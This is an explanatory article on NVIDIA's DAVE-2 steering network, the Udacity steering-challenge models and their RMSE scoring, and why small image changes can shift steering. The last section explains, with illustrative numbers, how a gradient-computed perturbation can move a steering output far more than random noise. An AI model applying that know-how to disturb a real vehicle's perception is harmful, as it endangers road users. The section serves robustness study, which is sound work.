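# Steering-angle prediction networks such as NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and their sensitivity to changes in the input image

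## How DAVE-2 turns camera images into steering

A steering network is a neural network that takes camera images of the road and outputs a steering command as a continuous number. The best-known example is DAVE-2, which engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network, which has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, steered a Lincoln sedan on public roads in New Jersey using images from a single camera. The network is small and its layout is public, so other groups could easily copy it. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Haavaldsen, Aasbø and Lindseth, 2019) describes DAVE-2 as the basis of most end-to-end driving research.

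DAVE-2 also became a standard subject for research on how small changes in an image can cause large changes in such networks' steering. Researchers call any change to the input image a perturbation. It may be natural, like rain or glare on the windshield, or come from a simulator or an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change. How much harm it does depends on what the network computes from the pixels and what its training images contained.

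### Driving as imitation

According to Haavaldsen and colleagues, the usual way to build a self-driving car in 2019 was still to divide the task into subproblems such as vision, localization, path planning and control, and write a module for each. End-to-end driving replaces these modules with one network trained to turn sensor input into driving output. Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2016 that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving. They expected a network that organizes its own processing to drive better and be smaller. The drawback is that engineers have no intermediate stage at which to check where the network has located the lane.

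DAVE-2 learned by imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded situations. Each training example pairs an image with the steering command the driver applied at that moment. The target is a number on a continuous scale, so the task is regression. (A classifier picks a category, and a perturbation either flips its answer or leaves it alone. A regression output can move by any amount.) The training software measures the network's error as the mean squared error, or MSE:

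$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ images, $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for it and $y_i$ is the driver's command. Because of the square, an error twice as large adds four times as much to the MSE. The backpropagation algorithm computes how the MSE would change with each weight, and the software then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the MSE.

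DAVE-2 had two predecessors. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30 by 32 pixel video image and a coarse laser range image. Its 29 hidden units connected these inputs to 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right, and the most active output unit set the direction. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, after which it drove the van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. In 2003 the US defense research agency DARPA funded DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), a model truck 50 centimeters long with two cameras. LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained its convolutional network, which had about 72,000 parameters, on 95,000 image pairs from parks, yards and construction sites (*Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through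 End-to-End Learning*). The truck averaged only about 20 meters between crashes in complex surroundings, but according to NYU's page on the project, it contributed to DARPA's decision to launch a larger program on learning robots. Two of its builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 and started DAVE-2, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

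### The network, layer by layer

The input to DAVE-2 is a strip of the camera image, 66 pixels high and 200 wide, in YUV format, where Y holds brightness and U and V hold color. A normalization layer first rescales the pixel values in a way that training does not change. NVIDIA did not publish the scaling, but Haavaldsen and colleagues map the pixels to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 in a network modeled on DAVE-2.

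Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one entry in a new grid, the feature map. One kernel might respond to a bright line that leans left. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, it can detect such a line anywhere in the image and needs few parameters. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each sum, because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to one linear layer.

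The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. The size of a feature map follows from a formula that *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* (2019) sets out for a smaller steering network:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{W - F + 2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

$W$ is the input width, $F$ the kernel width, $P$ the padding added at the border and $S$ the stride. The brackets mean rounding down, and the same formula gives the height. DAVE-2's first three convolutions use 5×5 kernels with stride 2, and the last two use 3×3 kernels with stride 1. With no padding, the first layer reduces a height of 66 to 31, since (66 − 5)/2 + 1 = 31.5, and a width of 200 to 98.

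Each kernel in the second layer spans all 24 feature maps of the first layer, so it has 5 × 5 × 24 = 600 weights, plus one constant called the bias. The layer has 36 such kernels, which gives 36 × 601 = 21,636 parameters. The table extends this calculation to the whole network. The numbers of feature maps come from a diagram in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017), which covers the same architecture.

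| Layer | Kernel and stride | Output (maps × height × width) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized input | none | 3 × 66 × 200 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 5×5, stride 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, stride 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5×5, stride 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3×3, stride 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
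| Flattening | none | 1,152 values | 0 |
| Fully connected | none | 100 values | 115,300 |
| Fully connected | none | 50 values | 5,050 |
| Fully connected | none | 10 values | 510 |
| Output | none | 1 value | 11 |
| Total | | | 252,219 |

The total agrees with NVIDIA's figure of 250 thousand parameters. The same sizes give 26.9 million connections, or multiplications per image, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure of 27 million.

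NVIDIA's diagram shows "1164 neurons" at the point where the network flattens the last feature maps into a single row of values, but 64 × 1 × 18 is 1,152. A reader asked about this in the comments on NVIDIA's blog post about the system, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, and got no answer. The label is most likely a mistake in the drawing. An extra fully connected layer of 1,164 neurons would bring the total to about 1.6 million parameters, which NVIDIA's own count rules out. The code in MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab*, a teaching exercise, connects the flattened values directly to the layer of 100 neurons.

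The last convolution outputs a single row of 18 positions across 64 feature maps. Each position draws on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, nearly the full height of the input image, and neighboring patches start 8 pixels apart. The order of the row therefore preserves left-right position, but information about height remains only if the feature maps encode it. The fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, then reduce the 1,152 values to one. NVIDIA's engineers meant the convolutions to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but noted that the two roles can't be cleanly separated when the network is trained end to end.

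DAVE-2 uses one frame at a time and has no memory of earlier ones, as NVIDIA confirmed to a reader. The car's ordinary adaptive cruise control sets the speed. LeCun and colleagues used single frames in DAVE because human steering changes slowly, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next command. A network given successive frames could infer that rate, and training would then teach it to continue whatever turn it was already making, so the robot would drive in circles.

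The 2016 paper does not specify the activation function, and reconstructions of the network use different ones. The MIT exercise uses ELU, while others use the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A network that a later study calls DAVE-2 is usually one of these reconstructions, with its own training data and weights.

### Why the output is 1/r

A car drives in a circle when its steering wheel is held in a turned position. DAVE-2 outputs the inverse of that circle's radius, $1/r$ with $r$ in meters, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. NVIDIA's team recorded the driver's steering angle from the car's internal data network and converted it to $1/r$ so that the steering command would not depend on one car's geometry.

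The radius $r$ would be a bad target because it is infinite on a straight road and jumps from one extreme to the other between a very slight left turn and a very slight right turn, whereas $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero. The inverse also suits the squared error because differences in $1/r$ better match the differences a driver would notice. Bends with radii of 1,000 and 2,000 meters are hard for a driver to tell apart, yet they differ by 1,000 in $r$ and only 0.0005 in $1/r$. A driver would certainly notice the difference between bends of 20 and 40 meters, which differ by 0.025 in $1/r$.

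To steer a real car, software has to turn $1/r$ back into an angle. A common approximation treats each axle as a single wheel in the middle of the car. With a distance $L$ between the axles, the front wheels must then point at an angle $\delta$ where

$$\tan \delta = L \cdot \frac{1}{r}$$

NVIDIA doesn't give the distance between the car's axles, so this example assumes 2.8 meters and a steering wheel that turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels. For a bend with a radius of 100 meters, the network's output, $1/r$, is 0.01, the front wheels turn by about 1.6 degrees, and the steering wheel turns by about 24. For a highway curve with a radius of 500 meters, the output is 0.002 and the front wheels turn by about a third of a degree.

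Highway driving requires outputs within a few thousandths of zero, so small errors matter. An error of 0.001 corresponds to 0.16 degrees at the front wheels. If it persists, the car's sideways displacement after a distance $s$ is roughly $0.001 \times s^2/2$. At 25 meters per second (90 km/h), the car drifts about 30 centimeters after one second and 1.25 meters after two. The network can correct the car's course as new images arrive, provided its errors on those images are not all in the same direction.

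### Training data and the problem of recovery

By the end of March 2016, NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of driving data. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with highway recordings from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The roads included tunnels, unpaved roads and residential streets with parked cars. NVIDIA recorded by day and at night, in clear weather, fog, snow and rain, and sometimes with a low sun causing glare off the road and the windshield. This variety matters because a network has some chance of coping with glare if its training images contained it. Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of the data showed each condition.

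The team labeled the recordings by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, and kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane. It sampled these at 10 frames per second, because a faster rate would have added only near-duplicates. At that rate, the full 72 hours of recordings could yield at most 2.6 million images. The team also raised the share of frames from curves, because drivers go straight most of the time and a network trained on an unadjusted sample is biased toward driving straight.

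Restricting the data to lane keeping also avoids a weakness of squared error. If drivers facing the same view sometimes steer left and sometimes right, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their commands, which may steer the car straight into whatever they were avoiding. DAVE-2 has only one output, so it cannot represent both options. ALVINN's 45 output units could, although Pomerleau found that at a fork its choice often oscillated between them.

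Recording more good driving does not teach a network to recover from its own errors. Pomerleau explained why in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a paper on a later version of ALVINN that learned from a human driver. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show the road from a misaligned car. When the network drives, its small errors eventually carry the car off center. The camera then captures views unlike anything in the training data, the network's output gets worse, and the car drifts further. To address this, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and corrected the steering direction for each copy.

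DAVE-2's training used augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, with labels adjusted where needed. NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded what the center camera would have recorded if the car were farther to the left or right. Software generated the shifts in between and rotated views in which the car points away from the direction of the road. The team drew the size of each shift or rotation from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. The trained network steers using only the center camera.

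Shifting the viewpoint exactly would require knowing the distance to everything in the picture. NVIDIA's software assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. This assumption works for the road surface but bends poles, cars and trees in the shifted image, and these artifacts later made the results of NVIDIA's own tests misleading.

Each altered image needs a new label, and the team chose the steering command that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. They give no formula. For a rough estimate, suppose the car is a distance $d$ off center and returns in an S-shaped path, curving one way for the first second and the other way for the next. At a speed $v$ the path is $2v$ meters long, and the curvature must be about $d/v^2$. For half a meter at 15 meters per second, the curvature is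 0.0022 per meter, a radius of 450 meters. At 30 meters per second, the curvature is a quarter of that. The right label for the same image thus depends on speed, which the network does not receive as an input. A reader also raised this in the comments on NVIDIA's blog post but got no answer. Presumably the network learns a compromise that suits typical speeds for the kind of road in the picture.

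The training data needed rotated views as well as shifted ones. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the team tested its network on a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. Trained with only shifted views, the robot drove for a few tens of meters and then drifted off. Bojarski and colleagues write in their 2020 account that they suspected the network could recover from being off center but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated views to the training data, the robot stayed on the path. This early test clearly showed that the network can handle the kinds of change included in its training and still fail on a closely related kind.

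### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA tested each trained network in a simulator before taking it on the road. The simulator replayed recorded video, about three hours and 100 miles of it from Monmouth County, New Jersey, and altered every frame to match the position the car would have reached under the network's steering. This makes it a closed-loop test, one in which the network's errors affect the images that follow. (In a recorded-image test the stored pictures stay the same whatever the network outputs.) When the simulated car strayed more than one meter from the lane center, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The score, which NVIDIA called autonomy, charges six seconds for each intervention, an estimate of the time a person needs to take over, re-center the car and switch the system on again:

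$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right) \times 100$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy score of 90 percent. The 2016 paper gives the formula and describes the test routes, but doesn't report DAVE-2's score on them.

In road tests, the team used a simpler measure, the fraction of time DAVE-2 steered the car, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The headline figure was about 98 percent, on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. DAVE-2 also steered for ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane divided highway, without any intervention.

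These results showed that a small network trained on steering alone can follow real roads, which was far from obvious in 2015, but they support little beyond that. If each intervention on the local drive took six seconds, 98 percent means that a person took the wheel every five minutes on average. An intervention for a slow drift lowers the percentage as much as one for a swerve toward oncoming traffic. The percentage also excludes the maneuvers the network could not do, and cruise control handled the speed. The ten-mile run without an intervention adds little evidence. According to the 2020 account, early versions averaged about 10 kilometers between interventions on the same highway. If failures come at random at that rate, about one in five ten-mile runs will have none.

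Neither figure measures how sensitive the network is to changes in the input image. The team did not compare its steering on the same route in different light, or alter an image and measure how much the steering output changed. They conclude that more work is needed to improve the network's robustness and to find ways to verify it.

NVIDIA's team also did not report DAVE-2's mean squared error (MSE), and experience with the earlier DAVE suggests that it would have been hard to interpret. LeCun and colleagues sorted DAVE's steering angles into left, straight and right, and found that the network disagreed with the human driver on 35.8 percent of the test frames. From the plotted steering, they judged that it would still have avoided nearly all the obstacles. Often it had only begun a turn slightly earlier or later than the driver, or had gone around an obstacle on the other side. A perturbation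 can therefore affect the error per frame much more than the quality of driving, or the reverse.

### From a steering angle to a trajectory

NVIDIA soon renamed the system PilotNet. The 2017 version kept the DAVE-2 architecture and still output $1/r$. By 2020, PilotNet instead output a trajectory of 100 points in space, one meter apart, showing where the car should go. A separate controller calculates the steering needed to follow it.

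Bojarski and colleagues give several reasons for predicting a trajectory instead of a steering angle. A real car's path depends on the steering angle, but also on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. The current angle gives no information about where the car is heading next. A system that produces only steering is also hard to combine with obstacle detection or maps, while a trajectory can be compared with either. Unlike DAVE-2, which gives a single answer, the later PilotNet outputs seven trajectories at once, for staying in the lane, for the stages of a lane change and for the branches of a fork, and a navigation system picks one.

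The 2020 version also uses a larger network, a modified form of ResNet, which is a much deeper standard architecture. Its first fully connected layer alone has about 2.6 million parameters, ten times as many as all of DAVE-2. Results for the 2016 design therefore may not apply to the 2020 version.

NVIDIA tracked progress by the mean distance between failures, the average distance the car covers before a person has to take over. Early versions averaged about 10 kilometers, and the best version in mid-2020 averaged about 500 kilometers on highways, with one camera and no maps, radar or laser sensors. The trajectory output accounts for only part of that gain, because NVIDIA also collected far more data and improved the controller over the same years. Giving the network finer resolution for distant parts of the road raised the average distance by about half on its own.

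The two figures being compared may not come from the same kind of test, either. The 10-kilometer figure comes from driving on the Garden State Parkway. NVIDIA's chart of the rise comes from a successor to its 2016 simulator, which counts a failure when a wheel touches the lane boundary. A road trip of about 1,300 kilometers from New Jersey to North Carolina and back gives some support for the rise. The car needed one intervention on the highway, though part of the trip was at night and in heavy rain. All these figures exclude places where highways split or merge.

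PilotNet remained research software. NVIDIA's 2020 post *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* presents it as a possible component of much larger production systems. In its accounts, NVIDIA names no production car that steers using only an angle predicted by a network, and it is not established whether any manufacturer sells one today. Researchers continued to use the older design. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, a 2023 comparison of camera images with images from a laser scanner, used a slightly modified PilotNet that output only a steering angle, because a simple network made it easier to attribute differences in driving to the input.

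## The Udacity challenge models and how their accuracy was scored

To test how a steering network responds to altered images, researchers need recordings of real driving and preferably a network already trained by someone else. From late 2016 they could get both from a steering-network contest run by Udacity, an online education company.

### The challenge and its data

Udacity announced in its public code repository, *Self-Driving Car* (2016), that it would build an open-source self-driving car with code from hundreds of students. It divided the work into challenges with cash and other prizes. Challenge 2 asked entrants to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. Udacity ranked the entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), which has the same unit as the steering labels.

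*End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images* (Heyse and Bouton, 2016) reports that three cameras at the front of the car each recorded 20 frames per second at 640 by 480 pixels, while the car logged its steering-wheel angle. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes the five drives in the challenge's training set. The longest, at 791 seconds, followed a two-lane road over a summit, with strong shadows and turns so tight that the center camera saw little of the road. The others were mostly on divided highways. None of the five descriptions mentions rain, fog or darkness.

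The drives last 28 minutes in total, compared with the 72 hours NVIDIA collected for DAVE-2. Three cameras recorded at 20 frames per second, so the training set's 101,397 images show about 33,800 distinct moments, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. The test set has about 5,600 images, or less than five minutes of driving if they all come from one camera.

This data came from Udacity, although some papers wrongly attribute it to NVIDIA. Du and colleagues write that the DAVE-2 system generated it, and Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, write that Udacity released the exact dataset NVIDIA had collected. In the title of its announcement, which Heyse and Bouton cite, Udacity credits "our Lincoln MKZ" with collecting the data in Mountain View, California. A download page for one of the recordings lists Udacity and the company Auro Robotics as its authors.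 NVIDIA recorded mainly in New Jersey and had collected its 72 hours of data by March 2016, whereas the first drive in Udacity's repository dates from September 29 of that year. The two datasets are easy to confuse because both teams put three cameras on a Lincoln.

Udacity released its material under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Users have made about 2,100 copies of the project's now-archived repository (Udacity, 2016). Several teams also published their code, and some published their trained weights. With the weights, researchers who compute perturbations can calculate how the output would change with each pixel (white-box access).

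Some entries also became standard targets partly because they were convenient. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a testing tool called DeepTest and chose the entries in second, third and sixth place because these used Keras, the programming library their tool supported. They did not include the winner, Komanda. The sixth-place team, Epoch, had not published its model's weights, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy from the team's instructions, and their findings about "Epoch" are about that copy.

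### The networks that became test subjects

DAVE-2 predicts the steering angle from a single frame. Most of the leading entries in the Udacity challenge also used motion, but in quite different ways, and this affects which image changes can alter their predictions.

Rambo, in second place, never receives an ordinary picture of the road. Its software converts three consecutive frames to grayscale and subtracts each from the next, which leaves two difference images. Three convolutional networks process these in parallel and a final layer merges their outputs. According to Tian and colleagues, two of the three follow DAVE-2 and the third follows a steering model from the company comma.ai. Subtraction removes whatever stays the same between frames. If the frames are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and every pixel in all of them becomes brighter by an amount $b$, the latest difference is

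$$(x_3 + b) - (x_2 + b) = x_3 - x_2$$

and the network receives the same input as before, provided no pixel reaches the top of its range. If only $x_3$ becomes brighter, the whole difference image shifts by $b$. A researcher who brightens one frame and a researcher who brightens the whole sequence are therefore running different tests on Rambo.

Chauffeur came third. A convolutional network reduces each frame to a set of features, and a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, turns the features from 100 consecutive frames into a steering angle. At 20 frames per second, that is five seconds of driving. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, which it updates by the rule

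$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory at step $t$, a list of numbers, and $g_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the previous output. The network also computes the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ at each step, which contain values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. When $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, the memory hardly changes. Simpler recurrent networks have trouble learning links between distant steps because the training signal fades as it passes back through the sequence, a problem the LSTM's additive update largely avoids. For Chauffeur, a change to one frame alters only one of 100 inputs, while lasting rain or fog alters all of them.

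Of the leading entries, Epoch is the most similar to DAVE-2 because it uses one convolutional network that takes a single image. According to Oinar and Kim, the team trained it with small rotations, mirrored images and random changes of brightness. The team also smoothed the sequence of output angles, which improved the score. The ranked entry therefore used earlier frames, even though the network took only one image at a time.

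Autumn used optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between two frames. Its software turned the flow into a color image, with hue for direction and brightness for speed, so that the team could start from a network already trained on ordinary pictures. The input to the convolutional network was a weighted average of several flow images. Oinar and Kim note that relying on flow alone has a weakness, because camera shake on an uneven road can resemble a change of course. They give no rank or score for Autumn, and neither they nor Tian and colleagues describe Rwightman, another entry that later researchers tested.

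Other models tested came from outside the contest. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three variants of DAVE-2 on Udacity's data to search for images on which the variants disagreed. They describe DAVE-orig as a full replica of NVIDIA's network. DAVE-norminit removes the first batch normalization layer, which rescales values using statistics gathered during training, and normalizes the random starting weights instead. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to keep the network from depending too heavily on any of them.

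DAVE-orig is probably not an exact replica of DAVE-2. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in it. DAVE-2's convolutions produce 24 + 36 + 48 + 64 + 64 = 236 feature maps, and its hidden fully connected layers have 100 + 50 + 10 = 160 units. Counting each map as one neuron gives DAVE-2 a total of 396, exactly 1,164 fewer. DAVE-orig therefore seems to include the layer of 1,164 neurons that appears in NVIDIA's diagram but is ruled out by its parameter count. DAVE-orig also has a batch normalization layer, whereas training does not change the normalization in DAVE-2.

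### The unit of the labels and the always-straight baseline

An RMSE of 0.05 is hard to interpret without a unit, and sources describe the unit of the steering labels differently. Du and colleagues describe the labels as $1/r$, as in NVIDIA's paper. Tian and colleagues describe them as fractions of a maximum angle of 25 degrees at the front wheels. The programmer dolaameng, who published a simple baseline for the challenge in *udacity-SDC-baseline*, refers to radians. Heyse and Bouton refer to steering-wheel angles.

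The size of the labels helps decide between these possibilities. Du and colleagues calculated that always predicting zero, meaning "straight", gives an RMSE of 0.2076 on the test set. This is also the typical size of a label.

- If the labels were $1/r$, the typical turn would have a radius of 4.8 meters, tighter than most cars can manage.
- If they were fractions of 25 degrees, the front wheels would typically point 5.2 degrees to one side. With the 2.8 meters between the axles assumed earlier for NVIDIA's car, that is a radius of about 31 meters, which suits a street corner.
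- If they are radians at the steering wheel, the typical angle is 11.9 degrees. With the earlier assumption of 15 degrees at the wheel for each degree at the tires, the radius is about 200 meters, which is plausible for a winding road.

The labels are therefore almost certainly steering-wheel angles in radians. If so, Komanda's winning RMSE of 0.0512 on the private part of the test data is about 2.9 degrees of steering-wheel rotation. Komanda's RMSE on the public part was 0.0483.

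Tian and colleagues list a "reported MSE" of 0.06 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.08 for Epoch, but these figures are RMSEs. If they were MSEs, the corresponding RMSEs would be 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28, and three of the top six entries would have done worse than the baseline that always predicts straight ahead. Results in other papers also fit RMSE. Oinar and Kim give Rambo's RMSE as 0.056, which rounds to 0.06. Du and colleagues found that one of their models, with an RMSE of 0.0709, would have come fourth, and another, with 0.1123, tenth. The third-place score must therefore lie between 0.056 and 0.071, which fits Chauffeur's 0.06, and the sixth-place score between 0.071 and 0.112, which fits Epoch's 0.08. The mislabelling matters because DeepTest uses a model's MSE to set how large a steering change counts as a fault.

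The table lists all errors as RMSE. The last three networks have no ranking, and their errors are converted from accuracy figures that Pei and colleagues published.

| Model | Input | Architecture | Rank | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | none | answers zero | none | 0.208 |
| Komanda | sequence of frames | convolutions over space and time, then an LSTM | 1 | 0.051 |
| Rambo | two differences between three grayscale frames | three merged CNNs | 2 | 0.056 |
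| Chauffeur | 100 frames | CNN, then an LSTM | 3 | 0.06 |
| Epoch | one frame | one CNN, outputs smoothed | 6 | 0.08 |
| Autumn | averaged optical-flow images | one CNN | unknown | unknown |
| DAVE-orig | one frame | DAVE-2 with batch normalization and probably an extra layer | none | 0.030 |
| DAVE-norminit | one frame | DAVE-orig without the first batch normalization | none | 0.024 |
| DAVE-dropout | one frame | fewer layers, with dropout | none | 0.020 |

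The errors of the DAVE variants are suspiciously low, about half the winner's, even though the networks are simpler. When Du and colleagues trained NVIDIA's architecture on the same data, its test RMSE was 0.0986, and Oinar and Kim got 0.1327 with theirs. The published details do not explain the difference, but Pei and colleagues may have used a different scale for the labels or measured the error on images too similar to the training images. The second explanation would fit another result from Du and colleagues, whose best model had an RMSE of 0.0212 on its training images and 0.0709 on the test set.

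### Why "99.9 percent" is a weak claim

Pei and colleagues report the accuracy of their three networks as 1 − MSE, which gives 99.91, 99.94 and 99.96 percent. MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted steering angles, so these percentages are not shares of correct answers. By the same formula, a predictor that always steers straight is 95.7 percent accurate on the challenge's test set.

The percentage also depends on the unit. If the labels were in degrees, a predictor that always answers "straight" would have an MSE of about 141 and an accuracy of minus 14,000 percent. With the labels converted to $1/r$, the same predictor would reach about 99.998 percent and score higher than all three networks. A more useful figure, which does not depend on the unit, is the share of this predictor's squared error that a network removes. It is about 94 percent for Komanda and 77 percent for the version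 of NVIDIA's network that Du and colleagues trained.

Straight roads only partly explain such high percentages. Heyse and Bouton sorted the frames of one drive of about ten minutes into left, straight and right, excluding stops at red lights and turns onto other roads. Only 46 percent of the frames counted as straight, though that share depends on their thresholds. The squared error is also low on gentle curves, because the labels there are small fractions of a radian.

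Networks sometimes default to predicting "straight". When Oinar and Kim shifted their training images by 30 to 60 pixels, their models tended to output a value near zero for every frame. Du and colleagues trained NVIDIA's architecture with heavy rotations, shadows and shifts. It reached an RMSE of 0.19 on held-out images, which would be 96 percent accuracy by the 1 − MSE formula, but always predicting "straight" gives an RMSE of 0.213. Maps of the pixels that influenced the network's output highlighted almost nothing.

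### What the average hides

A network can score near the top of the ranking and still steer dangerously. Suppose it matches the driver on all of the roughly 5,600 test frames except 14 in a row, where its steering-wheel angle is off by one radian (57 degrees). Its RMSE is 0.05, slightly better than Komanda's private score. Those 14 frames last 0.7 seconds. At 15 meters per second (54 km/h), with the same assumptions about the car as before, an error of that size moves the car 1.3 meters sideways and leaves it pointing 14 degrees off course.

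A network that is always wrong by 0.05 radians in the same direction has the same RMSE. At 25 meters per second, the car would drift about 1.5 meters in two seconds if nothing corrected it. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right from frame to frame largely cancel out. The RMSE is identical in all three cases because it does not depend on the order or direction of the errors.

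Models that use earlier frames may have a further advantage on recordings, because they can simply continue the current turn, which LeCun and colleagues gave DAVE single frames to prevent. Heyse and Bouton fitted a formula that combined their network's output with the driver's previous command:

$$\hat{s}_t = 0.042\, s^{\text{CNN}}_t + 0.954\, s_{t-1}$$

The fitted formula gave almost all the weight to the previous steering command and very little to the image. But using it for smoothing raised the RMSE from 0.203 to 0.488 and made the predictions lag behind the driver. An increase that large suggests that the formula was now working from its own earlier estimates instead of the driver's true commands. Komanda and Chauffeur receive no past steering commands, but they could estimate the current turn from the images.

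The evidence that memory improves the score is mixed. Oinar and Kim got an RMSE of 0.0718 with a network that included an LSTM and 0.0978 with a single-frame one. Du and colleagues found the reverse, 0.1123 with an LSTM and 0.0709 without. In both comparisons the networks also differed in other ways, so neither isolates the effect of memory.

A low error does not show that a network steers by the road. Du and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced their models. Their most accurate model responded to road markings but also to regularly spaced blotches with no obvious connection to steering, which they thought might be artifacts of the network's design. In their LSTM model, the influential pixels clustered around lane markings, other cars and the cars' shadows. Following the car ahead can work well on recordings from a busy highway, but it makes the steering depend on another feature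 that a change of light can disturb.

The programmer dolaameng warned entrants that RMSE may be irrelevant to how well a car drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) later confirmed that prediction error on recordings is not necessarily correlated with driving quality.

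## Why a small change in the image can move the steering output

A steering network's low error on recorded images does not guarantee low error on slightly different ones. DAVE-2 receives each image as 3 × 66 × 200 = 39,600 numbers, and all of them can change a little without a person noticing. How much the steering output then changes depends on how steeply it rises or falls around the original image. Anyone with the network's weights can calculate this steepness.

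### The gradient argument

Let $f(x)$ be the steering output for image $x$, and let $\eta$ be the perturbation, a list of small changes to the input values. If the changes are small enough, the network behaves almost like a linear function:

$$f(x + \eta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, \eta_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as input value $i$ increases. Backpropagation, which training uses to find the effect of each weight, also finds the effect of each input value.

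Suppose each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when every term in it is positive, so the worst perturbation raises each value with a positive gradient by $\varepsilon$ and lowers each value with a negative gradient by $\varepsilon$. The output then moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear function can fail on images that look unchanged if it has enough inputs. Small changes to the pixels add up, so their combined effect on the output grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same. Earlier explanations had attributed this weakness in image classifiers to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

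The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from a real network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the steering output from −1 to 1. The mean absolute gradient is 0.001, and $\varepsilon$ is 2/255, or two brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The worst perturbation moves the output by 39,600 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.31. If an output of 1 means that the front wheels turn 25 degrees, that is almost 8 degrees, enough to make a car on a straight road turn along a curve with a radius of about 20 meters.

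Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 2/255. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The variances of independent terms add up, so a sum of $n$ random terms of equal size is typically $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one term, not $n$ times. The square root of 39,600 is 199, and the output typically moves by only 0.0016, or 0.04 degrees at the front wheels. (If the gradients differ in size, the gap narrows somewhat. For gradients that follow a bell curve, it is about 160-fold.)

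A network can therefore tolerate camera noise well and still be very sensitive to a computed perturbation of the same size. Training on random noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit classifier that misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial images. After training with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations, it misclassified 86.2 percent with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with another.

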